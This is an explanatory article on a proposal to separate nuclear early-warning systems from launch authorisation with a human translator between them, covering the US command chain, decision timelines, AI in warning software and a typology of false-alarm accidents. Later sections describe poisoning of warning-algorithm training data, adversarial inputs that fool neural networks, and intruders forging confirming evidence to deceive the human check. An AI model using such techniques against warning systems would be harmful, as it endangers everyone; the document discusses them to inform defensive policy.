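# Separating nuclear early warning from launch authorisation, with a person between them

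## How a missile warning reaches the person who can order a launch

Nuclear early warning means detecting a possible missile attack and judging whether it is real. The United States does this with satellites, radars, computers and the staff who run them. The authorisation system is a second set of people, procedures and equipment, which authenticates a leader's order to use nuclear weapons and carries it to the launch crews. In November 2024 Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, proposed that nuclear powers separate the two systems and let nothing pass from warning to authorisation except through a person. How much this would change depends on how a warning travels today, and outsiders know the American chain best.

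In American usage, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through established lines of command. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment that make this possible. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes command and control as the ways and NC3 as the means. NC3 covers both early warning and the sending of orders. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The head of US Strategic Command has been responsible for all of NC3 since 2018. Separating warning from authorisation would therefore divide a system that the Pentagon manages as a single enterprise.

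That enterprise has to meet two demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls "always/never". Officers must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, under any conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Meeting the first demand makes the second harder, because every extra route by which an order can reach a silo after an attack must also be guarded. A launch on a false warning doesn't fit neatly under either demand. The president gives an authentic order and the crews carry it out as trained, but there is no attack. Safeguards against unauthorised use don't prevent such a launch, because the president has authorised it.

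### From the heat plume to the assessment

If a missile left a silo in Russia, infrared sensors on US satellites would detect the heat of its exhaust and send the data to the ground. These satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began to deploy in 2011. They succeeded the Defense Support Program satellites, which first flew in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two of those older satellites in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

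*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), which draws on interviews with a former head of Strategic Command and a former Joint Staff official, reports that ground stations process the data and immediately send it to three places. These are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

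According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), the system automatically generates an alert if the processed data crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. Software then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time left, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to estimate whether the alarm is genuine. Analysts verify the results under time pressure, after software has already selected and classified them. Saltini and colleagues pieced together parts of this account from open documents, so its outline is more reliable than its details.

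Radar detects a missile after the infrared satellites do, because the missile first has to climb into the radar's view. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, track missiles in the middle of their flight and estimate where they came from and where they will land. Infrared sensors measure heat, so the Defense Support Program satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Radars measure radio waves that bounce off an object, and a forest fire doesn't follow a ballistic path. A false reading in one type of sensor is therefore unlikely to appear in the other at the same time and place. The official name for this cross-check is "dual phenomenology".

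Accounts differ on how binding the cross-check is. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only if at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. Knight-Boyle writes that warning teams report a first estimate of their confidence soon after the satellites detect a launch, and that a president might order a strike before the radars have provided any data. The Pentagon says that two sources using different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation", which reads like a standard for confidence rather than a binding requirement. The sensors also feed shared computers and displays, where the faults behind the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 occurred.

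The Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, divides the warning process into four steps. Surveillance is the detection and reporting of events by the sensors. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff test whether the information is valid, using automated displays and then voice calls to the sensor sites. Assessment, the last step, is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress, based on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's own view of whether that data is valid. So a person already stands between the machines and the president. The voice calls are also a real check, because somebody at a radar site can report that the radar shows nothing.

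### From the assessment to the order

The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference call. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and the president joins last, if at all. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command centre would probably bring the president in at once.

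Up to this point the call is about what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, officials open a more formal call, the nuclear decision conference. This step is the closest present procedure comes to a boundary between warning and authorisation. The boundary is weak because the command centre that receives the warnings also runs the decision conference and produces the launch order, and the participants may well be the same people.

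The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president may choose one, ask planners for another option if time allows, or wait. Some advisers may be out of reach, and the president can ignore the rest. To give an order, the president proves their identity by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code does not launch anything, though many people think it does.

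Once the president has decided to launch, the command centre uses software to turn the decision into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the message and unlock the weapons. Launch crews open locked safes and compare the codes in the message with codes on sealed cards. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part. Each squadron of 50 silo missiles has five crews of two officers, and a launch depends on a form of voting among the crews. The procedure requires all of them to check that the order is genuine but not to check the warning behind it, so if the president acts on a false warning, nobody later in the process checks whether the attack is real.

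### The minutes available

The missile's flight time limits how long all of this can take. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russia and perhaps half that for one fired from the sea, closer to American shores. In the table, the president's share of the time is an outside analysts' estimate reported by the Service, and the other timings are Knight-Boyle's.

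| Stage | Who or what acts | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites | Almost at once after launch | Data |
| Processing and alert | Ground stations and their software | Immediately after detection | Data, sorted by rule |
| First report | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | Shortly after detection | Judgement |
| Tracking | Ground radars | About 10 minutes after the launch of an intercontinental missile | Data |
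| Assessment | NORAD commander | Revised as data arrives | Judgement |
| Decision | President, with any advisers on the call | Less than 10 minutes | Judgement, then order |
| Launch message | Pentagon command centre | About 1 minute | Order |
| Execution | Launch crews | Message arrives within seconds; submarines ready to fire after about 15 minutes | Launch |

In the 30-minute case, if the radars pick up the missile 10 minutes in, that leaves 20 minutes for the final assessment, the briefing, the decision, the message and the crews' own work. In the 15-minute case, the entire chain, including detection, has to fit into 15 minutes. The president's "less than 10 minutes" is whatever the other steps leave, so any delay in the earlier steps shortens it. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic weapons to shorten it further because they are harder to track.

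The time pressure comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before the attack has destroyed them. Some writers call this launch on warning; others distinguish the two. During the Cold War the United States planned for a Soviet strike with thousands of warheads and wanted the president to be able to respond before most of them had landed. Missiles in silos cannot move, but submarines at sea might well survive and bombers can take off early, so a president could wait and still retaliate. Waiting is hard because the attack could also damage the command system and leave the president unable to reach the surviving submarines. The Congressional Research Service considers the danger to the command system more important than the danger to the weapons. The process is "not designed to debate the decision", according to Michael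 Hayden, a former director of the CIA.

Critics want to remove the option. They argue that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within the 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war. Without the option, they say, a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that nothing forces a president to use it. They add that a president or adviser would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that an enemy who might face a prompt reply is easier to deter. The two sides disagree mainly about how a person would behave with a few minutes and an alarming report. No American president has had to make that decision, so the defenders' view of how one would behave is a prediction.

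### Software and AI in the warning half

Automation in early warning dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment linked air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. It is harder to say how much of today's automation counts as AI, and public statements appear to conflict. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Two months earlier, Sylvia Mishra had said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) that AI was already used in sensors and early-warning components that feed NC3.

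Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AI and what counts as part of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), reported on a workshop of 30 specialists held that February. According to its report, the United States uses "classic AI", meaning software that follows rules written by people, to fuse data for early warning. The military is probably exploring machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. It is unclear whether the military is considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI is therefore already in NC3 if AI includes rule-based fusion and NC3 includes the sensors, but public sources show no learned models inside the formal decision process. Shanahan himself thought that AI would almost certainly enter the neighbouring systems, where it could shape a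 leader's picture of events without the leader knowing.

Saltini and colleagues go further and judge it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because those laboratories do research and do not run the warning centres. Their better evidence is that in 2025 the head of Strategic Command described AI as central to modernising NC3, while insisting that humans would keep the final decision.

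Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce the number of false tracks. Agahi writes that, as of November 2026, existing warning systems are semi-automated and still depend on human operators to interpret incoming data.

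The newer project is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for which the Pentagon invited bids until 24 September 2026. The unit wants AI software that fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within two. The software must attach confidence scores to its alerts, show its reasoning, and deliver its results both as displays for people and as a direct feed that drives automated command-and-control workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the request in missile defence, where the final step is firing an interceptor and speed is clearly an advantage. Most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, so a fused picture made for interceptors could also reach the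 people who assess a nuclear attack, but the solicitation is not evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch.

### What is secret, and how other states differ

The United States regularly tests its NC3 equipment, including through simulated launches of silo missiles twice a year, but the results are classified. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, no outsider can state the overall probability that an order would get through and take effect. The public therefore cannot check with numbers whether the system meets the "always" half of the demand.

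Other countries disclose less. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues counted at least fifteen NC3 systems worth studying, but acknowledged that secrecy limits what outside researchers can claim. Saltini and colleagues offer a rough comparison. Russia, like the United States, has a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. It also has Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ensuring retaliation. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to replace, which makes it easier to install new technology quickly. Authority rests with the Nuclear Command Authority in India and the National Command Authority in Pakistan, both under the prime minister. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure around them, so the failure of a single site could do more damage.

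## The proposal to separate warning from authorisation

Klare and Liang proposed the separation in *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), a brief for the incoming US administration. Most of the brief is about the risks of military AI, and the proposal takes up three sentences near the end. They write that requiring a person to translate the warning system's output into an input for the authorisation system "would create a firebreak that would prevent several categories of accident". They add that it would ease worries about unreliable algorithms in decision-support systems, the software that helps commanders interpret events and choose a response.

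Klare and Liang's first reason is that warning software has to be trained on simulations, because no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack. The software may then overfit, learning patterns peculiar to its training examples. They imagine a warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It might pick up signs that mean nothing in practice, and later mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. Such algorithms are also opaque, so officers may not be able to tell why one has raised an alarm. Finally, an enemy could secretly tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Klare and Liang point out that even a failed attempt could be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believed it had succeeded might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid.

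The argument about data is weaker for software that recognises missiles, because engineers can train and check it on real heat plumes from missile tests and space launches. They can't do the same for software that judges whether a group of missiles amounts to a nuclear attack.

All of these reasons concern why a warning might be wrong or hard to check. A gap between warning and authorisation limits what a wrong warning can set off, but the person in the gap still has to correct it. Klare and Liang don't specify who this person is, what they can see or what they may refuse, and they don't list the "several categories of accident". They recommend that the modernised NC3 system keep the old system's layers of human oversight and leave out extra software functions. The proposal is therefore partly an attempt to preserve existing oversight before new software replaces it.

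### Where the gap would go

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring includes collecting and assessing information about forces and events. Decision-making is the review and consultation over whether to use nuclear weapons, and force direction is carrying out the decision. A gap could go between decision-making and force direction, so that only a person's order could reach the launch crews. It could also go between situation monitoring and decision-making, so that warning software could not feed directly into the president's conference.

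Klare and Liang's wording could describe either gap. The later one largely exists in the United States already, because only the president can order a launch. The earlier one would be a bigger change, because sensor data now also reaches the Pentagon command centre without passing through the NORAD commander. Only the earlier gap would let someone stop a false warning before it reaches the president.

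"Separate" can also mean several things.

| What is separate | What this means in practice | What can still get across |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | No cable or radio link joins the two systems | Whatever a person types or says, including a false report |
| Software | The systems share a network, but no program may pass data between them | Faults in the shared equipment, or an intruder who changes the rules |
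| Organisation | Different staffs under different commanders run the two systems | Errors in any data that both staffs rely on |
| Legal authority | The people who judge whether an attack is under way cannot order a launch | A false picture of events that the person with authority believes |

The United States separates warning from authorisation in law, but the organisations responsible for them overlap, most plainly in the Pentagon command centre. One kind of separation doesn't guarantee another. Unconnected computer systems offer little protection against a false warning if one tired officer retypes what appears on one screen into the other. Even independent staffs can both be wrong if they depend on the same faulty computer.

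### Copying, approving and translating

Suppose that two minutes after an apparent launch, warning software reports with 90 per cent confidence that thirty missiles are rising from a silo field in Russia and heading for North Dakota. The report is false, but ground radars could not detect real missiles for another eight minutes, so they cannot yet disprove it. An officer sits between the warning system and the authorisation system, and what happens next depends on what the officer is assigned to do.

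If the job is to copy, the officer reads "thirty missiles, North Dakota, 90 per cent" from one screen and types it into another. They need to know how to read the display and fill in the form. They can refuse a message that is garbled or comes from the wrong source, but they have no authority to question its content. Copying still has some value because malicious code on the warning network can't reach the other network through a typed sentence, and the warning software can't start a launch procedure by itself. But a false report still gets through unchanged, and it may look more reliable because an officer sent it.

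If the job is to approve, the officer sees the same message with a button to pass it and a button to reject it. To choose well, they need to know the rules for passing a warning, whether the satellites are working properly and whether any other sensor agrees. They can't change the message to say what they actually know, which is that one kind of sensor has reported something and another can't yet confirm it. If they pass the message, it goes on with its 90 per cent figure and without their doubts. If they reject it and the missiles are real, they have hidden an attack from the president. Many officers would probably pass it.

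An officer whose job is to translate the software's message calls the ground station and learns that one satellite shows the plumes while another, covering the same field, shows nothing. The officer then writes their own statement, for example that one satellite shows thirty launches, a second shows none, radar cannot confirm for several minutes, and an attack is unlikely. The authorisation side receives this statement and none of the software's output. The officer can refuse to call the event an attack and can report that they don't know.

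Translation demands much more of the officer. They have to know how the satellites and software go wrong and what a real attack would probably look like. They also need information that hasn't passed through the same software, and they need to know which of their sources relied on AI. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI behind an assessment that supports nuclear options, which would help a translator.

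Having an officer interpret the warning also takes time. If the thirty missiles were real, an officer who waited for radar confirmation would use up a third of the flight time and leave the president less time to decide. An officer who interprets warnings can make errors that one who only relays them can't, such as dismissing a real attack or reporting an ambiguous signal as a definite one.

The NORAD commander's assessment is already close to translation. Under the proposal, the translator would be the only route from warning to authorisation. That would give the translator a lot of influence over what the president hears, which presidents may not want. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts nuclear safeguards into three types. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, containment limits the damage from one compromised part,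 and soundness of command checks the orders given at the top. Torges observes that checks on soundness often meet resistance because they constrain the commander, who typically has to agree to them. A translator would check information rather than orders, but the same resistance seems likely.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The similar-sounding requirement for a "human in the loop" can be much weaker. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reproduces a 2012 Pentagon definition that applies the phrase to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts unless somebody intervenes. Neither phrase covers where the operator's information comes from.

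A launch process can have a human in the loop even if software detects an attack, judges that it is real, ranks the possible responses and drafts the launch order, as long as the president has to approve the order. The president's only role is then to approve, and no person has translated the warning into an order. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, makes the related point that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

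The phrase "in the loop" has had a broader meaning. Klare and Liang quote a description of past practice in which people verified and analysed the information from the command system, dealt with its technical problems and made the launch decision. Some state pledges also cover actions that inform a decision as well as actions that carry it out. In this broader sense, an officer who checks a warning is also in the loop. But the nuclear states have no agreed definition, and even the broader meaning doesn't require the officer to restate the warning or prevent the data from bypassing them.

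### The older meaning of firebreak

In nuclear strategy, "firebreak" usually means the divide between conventional and nuclear war. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, explains that a wide firebreak means a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The firebreak rests on a belief that nuclear weapons are different in kind from all others. The strategist Herman Kahn thought there could be further firebreaks within a nuclear war, such as a shared refusal to attack cities.

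Klare had used "firebreak" in the older sense forty years before the brief. In *Intervention and the Nuclear Firebreak in the Middle East* (1984), published by the Middle East Research and Information Project, Klare warned that the United States was eroding the firebreak from both sides, because new conventional weapons were approaching the power of the smallest nuclear ones and new neutron shells would let ordinary artillery fire nuclear as well as conventional rounds.

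These two firebreaks guard against different risks. Leaders losing a conventional war might decide to use nuclear weapons even with accurate information, and an officer between warning and authorisation would not prevent that. A false warning could also cause a nuclear launch when there is no conventional war to escalate.

A conventional war could still make the translator's job harder. *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that for much of the nuclear age, strategic warning systems were largely distinct from the systems that supported conventional forces. An enemy had little reason to attack them in a conventional war, because doing so would clearly signal a nuclear attack and would not weaken the other side's conventional operations. Increasingly, the same sensors and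 networks support both nuclear warning and conventional forces. If an enemy destroyed a shared radar, the translator would have to judge whether the enemy wanted to blind conventional forces or was about to launch nuclear missiles. Separating warning from authorisation would not undo this mixing of systems, which Klare and Liang call entanglement.

### From human translation to automated firebreaks

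The Arms Control Association has since taken up the idea with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the partners' plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them for the United States in tabletop exercises, and then ask specialists on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there. The partners use "firebreaks" for any solution that might prevent the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations, which is much broader than a gap between two systems. The project's public description lists no options. In August 2026 the association wrote in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* that it was working to advance technically sound solutions.

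Its executive director, Daryl Kimball, had offered a more specific version a month earlier, in a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) acknowledged Klare and Liang's research and called for "automated, fail safe" tripwires or firebreaks in command systems that would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approved it. He also wanted AI that assists early warning to remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority, a requirement the 2024 brief did not specify. Like the project's partners, Kimball said that a human in the loop could not prevent every category of accident; for example, misconfigured software intended mainly for conventional forces could cause accidental nuclear use.

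Kimball (2026) repeated the call in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the September editorial in the association's journal, *Arms Control Today*. The editorial proposed that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to escalation.

With human translation, nothing passes from the warning system to the launch system until a person writes a message. An automated firebreak instead relies on a machine to keep an existing route closed until a person approves. The machine doesn't get tired or give in to a superior, and it can stop an AI agent that acts faster than any officer could. But it can only check that a person has approved, not whether they had good grounds, so it would let a launch go ahead if the president believed a false warning and approved it.

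The automated block must also recognise which actions lead to escalation, which is easy for a launch message but hard for an order that sends conventional drones near an enemy's missile base. A block that malfunctions could stop a genuine order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never demand. If the block runs on the same network as the AI it is meant to restrain, one fault could disable both. Physical disconnection avoids this shared fault, but where no connection exists, an automated block has nothing to stop. Of Kimball's two measures, disconnection therefore makes most sense between warning and launch, and automated blocks make most sense around AI elsewhere in the command system.

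*Arms Control Today* returned to the subject in its November issue with two features. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other is about mitigating the risks of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind. Such a review could at least establish whether a country's warning and authorisation systems are separate now and, if so, in which of the four ways.

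### The case for AI throughout early warning

Some former officials who want a person to make the nuclear decision also want much more AI in the systems that lead up to it. Chris McGuire worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on AI policy at the White House. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. McGuire argued that AI has to be throughout the NC3 system and will be hugely beneficial to detection and early warning, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. In McGuire's view, involving the president takes a few very stressful minutes, while removing the president would add a lot of risk for little gain.

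Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, gave reasons for using AI earlier in the process. It might detect an attack sooner and combine intelligence faster and more accurately, which would give the president more time and better information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also lists extra decision time among AI's possible stabilising effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is more cautious, favouring AI in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance while preserving human judgement in critical decisions.

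McGuire agrees with the 2024 brief that no machine should order a nuclear attack. Separating the warning system from the authorisation system doesn't prohibit AI in either, so both positions can allow some AI in early warning. A country could let AI sort its satellite data and still require an officer to restate the result. But Klare and Liang think it premature to rely on algorithms even for finding patterns in warning data, whereas McGuire expects large benefits from them. McGuire also reserves only the first decision to use nuclear weapons for people, and accepts that they will delegate decisions after that and that AI may make many of them, perhaps including decisions on further nuclear use. Klare and Liang don't limit their separation to the first decision.

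The two positions also conflict over how to use the same minutes. AI can't bring a missile into a radar's view sooner, and software already processes satellite data almost immediately. Most of the time AI could save is therefore in the human steps, where people compare sources, agree on an assessment and brief the president. A translator would need time for those same steps. AI could help without replacing the translator, for instance by pointing out that data from two satellites conflict. Agahi likewise sees room for AI to improve how warning information is processed, verified and presented.

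The two positions are harder to reconcile on software that recommends a response. Vaddi suggested that AI could advise a president which targets mattered less or were already destroyed, while Kimball would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. If warning software fed such a program directly, a false warning could reach the president as a list of targets before any officer had judged whether there was an attack. A gap between monitoring and decision-making would rule out that connection, which protecting only the final decision would allow.

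## Accident theory and the kinds of accident a break would stop

Klare and Liang expected a break between warning and authorisation to prevent accidents, but they didn't explain how such accidents come about. The best-known theory of accidents in complicated technology is by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, and that the usual precautions can create new kinds of accident by making the system more complicated.

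In this theory, two properties together make accidents inevitable. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling, that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". AHRQ, an American health-care research agency, says that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. In a system with both properties, the effects of an unplanned interaction spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

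### Nuclear forces as a test of the theory

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives. Nuclear command is a hard test of Perrow's theory, because everyone involved badly wants to avoid an accident and officers work under strict discipline. Sagan still found a series of near-accidents, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

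On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly signalled that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later a US radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating an attack. The station reported a missile on its way to Florida, and staff found the mistake only after no explosion followed. Neither the satellite nor the tape was dangerous, but it would have been hard to plan for both at the same moment.

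Nobody has started a nuclear war by accident, so the same record can support opposite conclusions. An optimist can say that the safeguards worked every time. Sagan credits individual common sense, Soviet restraint and luck. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives most of the credit to conservative engineering, especially keeping software out of critical functions. Even Perrow used early warning as an example of independent sensors giving operators plenty of information, according to a summary reprinted on a cryptography blog (iang, 2004, *Normal Accident Theory*).

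Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, written late in the Cold War, offers a way to reconcile these views. Bracken thought a single fault in peacetime was very unlikely to cause a war, and less likely than 25 years earlier, because each layer of the system had brought new checks. Staff dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. Bracken thought the danger came from several faults close together during a crisis, when forces were already on alert. Going on alert removes some of the checks that normally slow a reaction.

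Bracken also thought the shift from loose to tight coupling was the greatest change in nuclear forces over those 25 years. A conventional army can lose one unit and fight on, but a single submarine close to the coast might destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership. Nuclear forces therefore came to depend on immediate warning and prearranged reactions.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, traced the coupling to the weakness of the command system. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) says that both superpowers doubted they could retaliate after absorbing an attack, because a small number of warheads could kill their leaders or cut them off from their forces. They therefore prepared to launch on warning, and in a crisis were all too ready to strike first. *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (Blair, 1993) also points to early-warning systems of questionable reliability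 and a tendency to delegate launch authority. Blair later described the result as "going to war by checklist" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, 2007).

### What a pause changes

A break loosens the coupling at one link. While the translator finds out what has happened, the warning can't trigger anything on the authorisation side. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. A break likewise works even when nobody foresaw the fault that caused the false warning.

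The pause can't be long if the state wants to keep the option of launch under attack. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, estimates that in an attack by Russian land-based missiles the president has to choose a response by about the seventeenth minute. Radar confirmation comes between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so a translator who waited for it would leave the president two to seven minutes to choose. There would be no time to spare if the missiles came from a submarine.

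The break loosens the link between the warning and the launch order, but it doesn't relax the deadline for deciding. Giving up launch under attack would. Delay does no harm when a warning is false, because no missiles are coming, but the translator, the person between the warning and the order, doesn't yet know that it is false.

### Test data, failed parts and harmless events

Klare and Liang did not name the accidents they meant, so the seven types below are a reconstruction based on the history of false warnings, engineering studies and the reasons they gave for their proposal. Another analyst might divide the accidents differently.

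Test data can enter a live channel when somebody connects the operational system to an exercise program that simulates an attack, as happened in 1979. The displays then show a realistic attack, and without a break, the simulated missiles could pass straight into software that prepares response options. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 warning as a real attack, because a good exercise supplies all the data a real attack would. A translator has to look outside that data, and could stop the warning by phoning the radar and satellite stations, whose own equipment would show nothing, and by asking whether anyone was running an exercise.

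A break helps only if the test data enters on the warning side. Leveson describes an analysis of a missile-defence system in which engineers found that a command meant for a simulator could reach a live interceptor. The launch station sent the control computer a message whenever live missiles replaced simulators, but the message took a short time to arrive. Every component was working as intended. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Both errors arose beyond the point where a translator would sit.

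**A failed component** can change the content of messages between computers, so that a zero in the field for missiles detected becomes some other number. A failed chip did this in 1980. If automated systems read that field directly, they respond to missiles that no sensor has detected. The translator (the person between warning and launch authorisation) can stop the warning by comparing the message with its source. They would have to notice that command posts are receiving different numbers, or that the numbers change in a way that no attack would produce. This is probably the easiest of the seven types to catch, because a random fault rarely produces data that look like a real attack. It is harder to catch if the part fails upstream of every display, because all the displays will then show the same false numbers.

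**Some false alarms come from real but harmless events.** On 5 October 1960 the warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, after the radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon as it rose. The system's specification made no allowance for the moon, as Borning explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). The radar was working, so a translator who asked the station to check its equipment would have found nothing wrong. They would have had to notice that an ordinary event could explain the signal, or that a different kind of sensor showed no missiles. That takes broad knowledge, including the positions of the sun and moon and the schedule of space launches. Without a break, the system could pass on the 99.9 per cent figure unchanged.

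### Unfamiliar conditions and forged inputs

**An algorithm may meet conditions that were absent from its training.** Klare and Liang's example was software that mistakes a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Older, rule-based software has a similar weakness. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that it often performs poorly in novel situations because it can only follow the rules it was given. New situations are becoming more common. According to Blair, missiles that can change direction in flight have produced confusing tracks, and officials several times alerted Presidents George W. Bush and Obama to ambiguous threats as they unfolded, which never happened during the Cold War.

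Without a break, a program that recommends responses could start from the software's label, "nuclear attack". The translator could intervene when the label arrives, but only by noticing that the event resembles nothing in the training data. The software's confidence score may not show this, because a model can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar case. The translator would need to know roughly what the training data contained and see the tracks before the software classified them, because someone who sees only the label has almost no chance of catching the error.

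**Forged or poisoned inputs.** An attacker can feed false data to a working system or tamper with the data used to train it. Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019 how specially made inputs can fool neural networks into confident misidentification, a weakness that had no known complete solution at the time. Blair warned that intruders in the warning networks could corrupt the data a president's decision would depend on. If software on the authorisation side accepts that data automatically, the intruder needs to defeat only the warning system.

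With a break, the intruder also has to deceive a person. The translator could catch the forgery by checking a source the intruder hasn't reached and noticing that it conflicts with the warning. A forgery is harder to catch than a failed chip because the intruder wants the warning to look right. A competent intruder would study the translator's routine and forge the confirming evidence too, perhaps including the telephone call. Leveson gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It made the control system register them as spinning too slowly, so the system sped them up until they wore out. A translator given false information could make the same sort of mistake while following every procedure.

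### Automatic alerts and mutual escalation

**Raw warning data can set off an automatic change in posture.** The data can reach bases and commanders at the same time. According to Bracken, American missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher alert level during the 1979 false warning. In 1980 the crews of about a hundred B-52 bombers prepared for take-off, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The president was not involved in either case.

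Klare and Liang's wording covers systems that authorise nuclear *use*, which does not include starting a bomber's engines. A break placed only before the launch order would not prevent such reactions. To prevent them, the translator would have to come before the point where data branches off to the bases, and alert orders would need the same human statement as launch orders. The translator would have to notice that the report was unconfirmed and consider what an enemy would conclude from seeing the bombers move.

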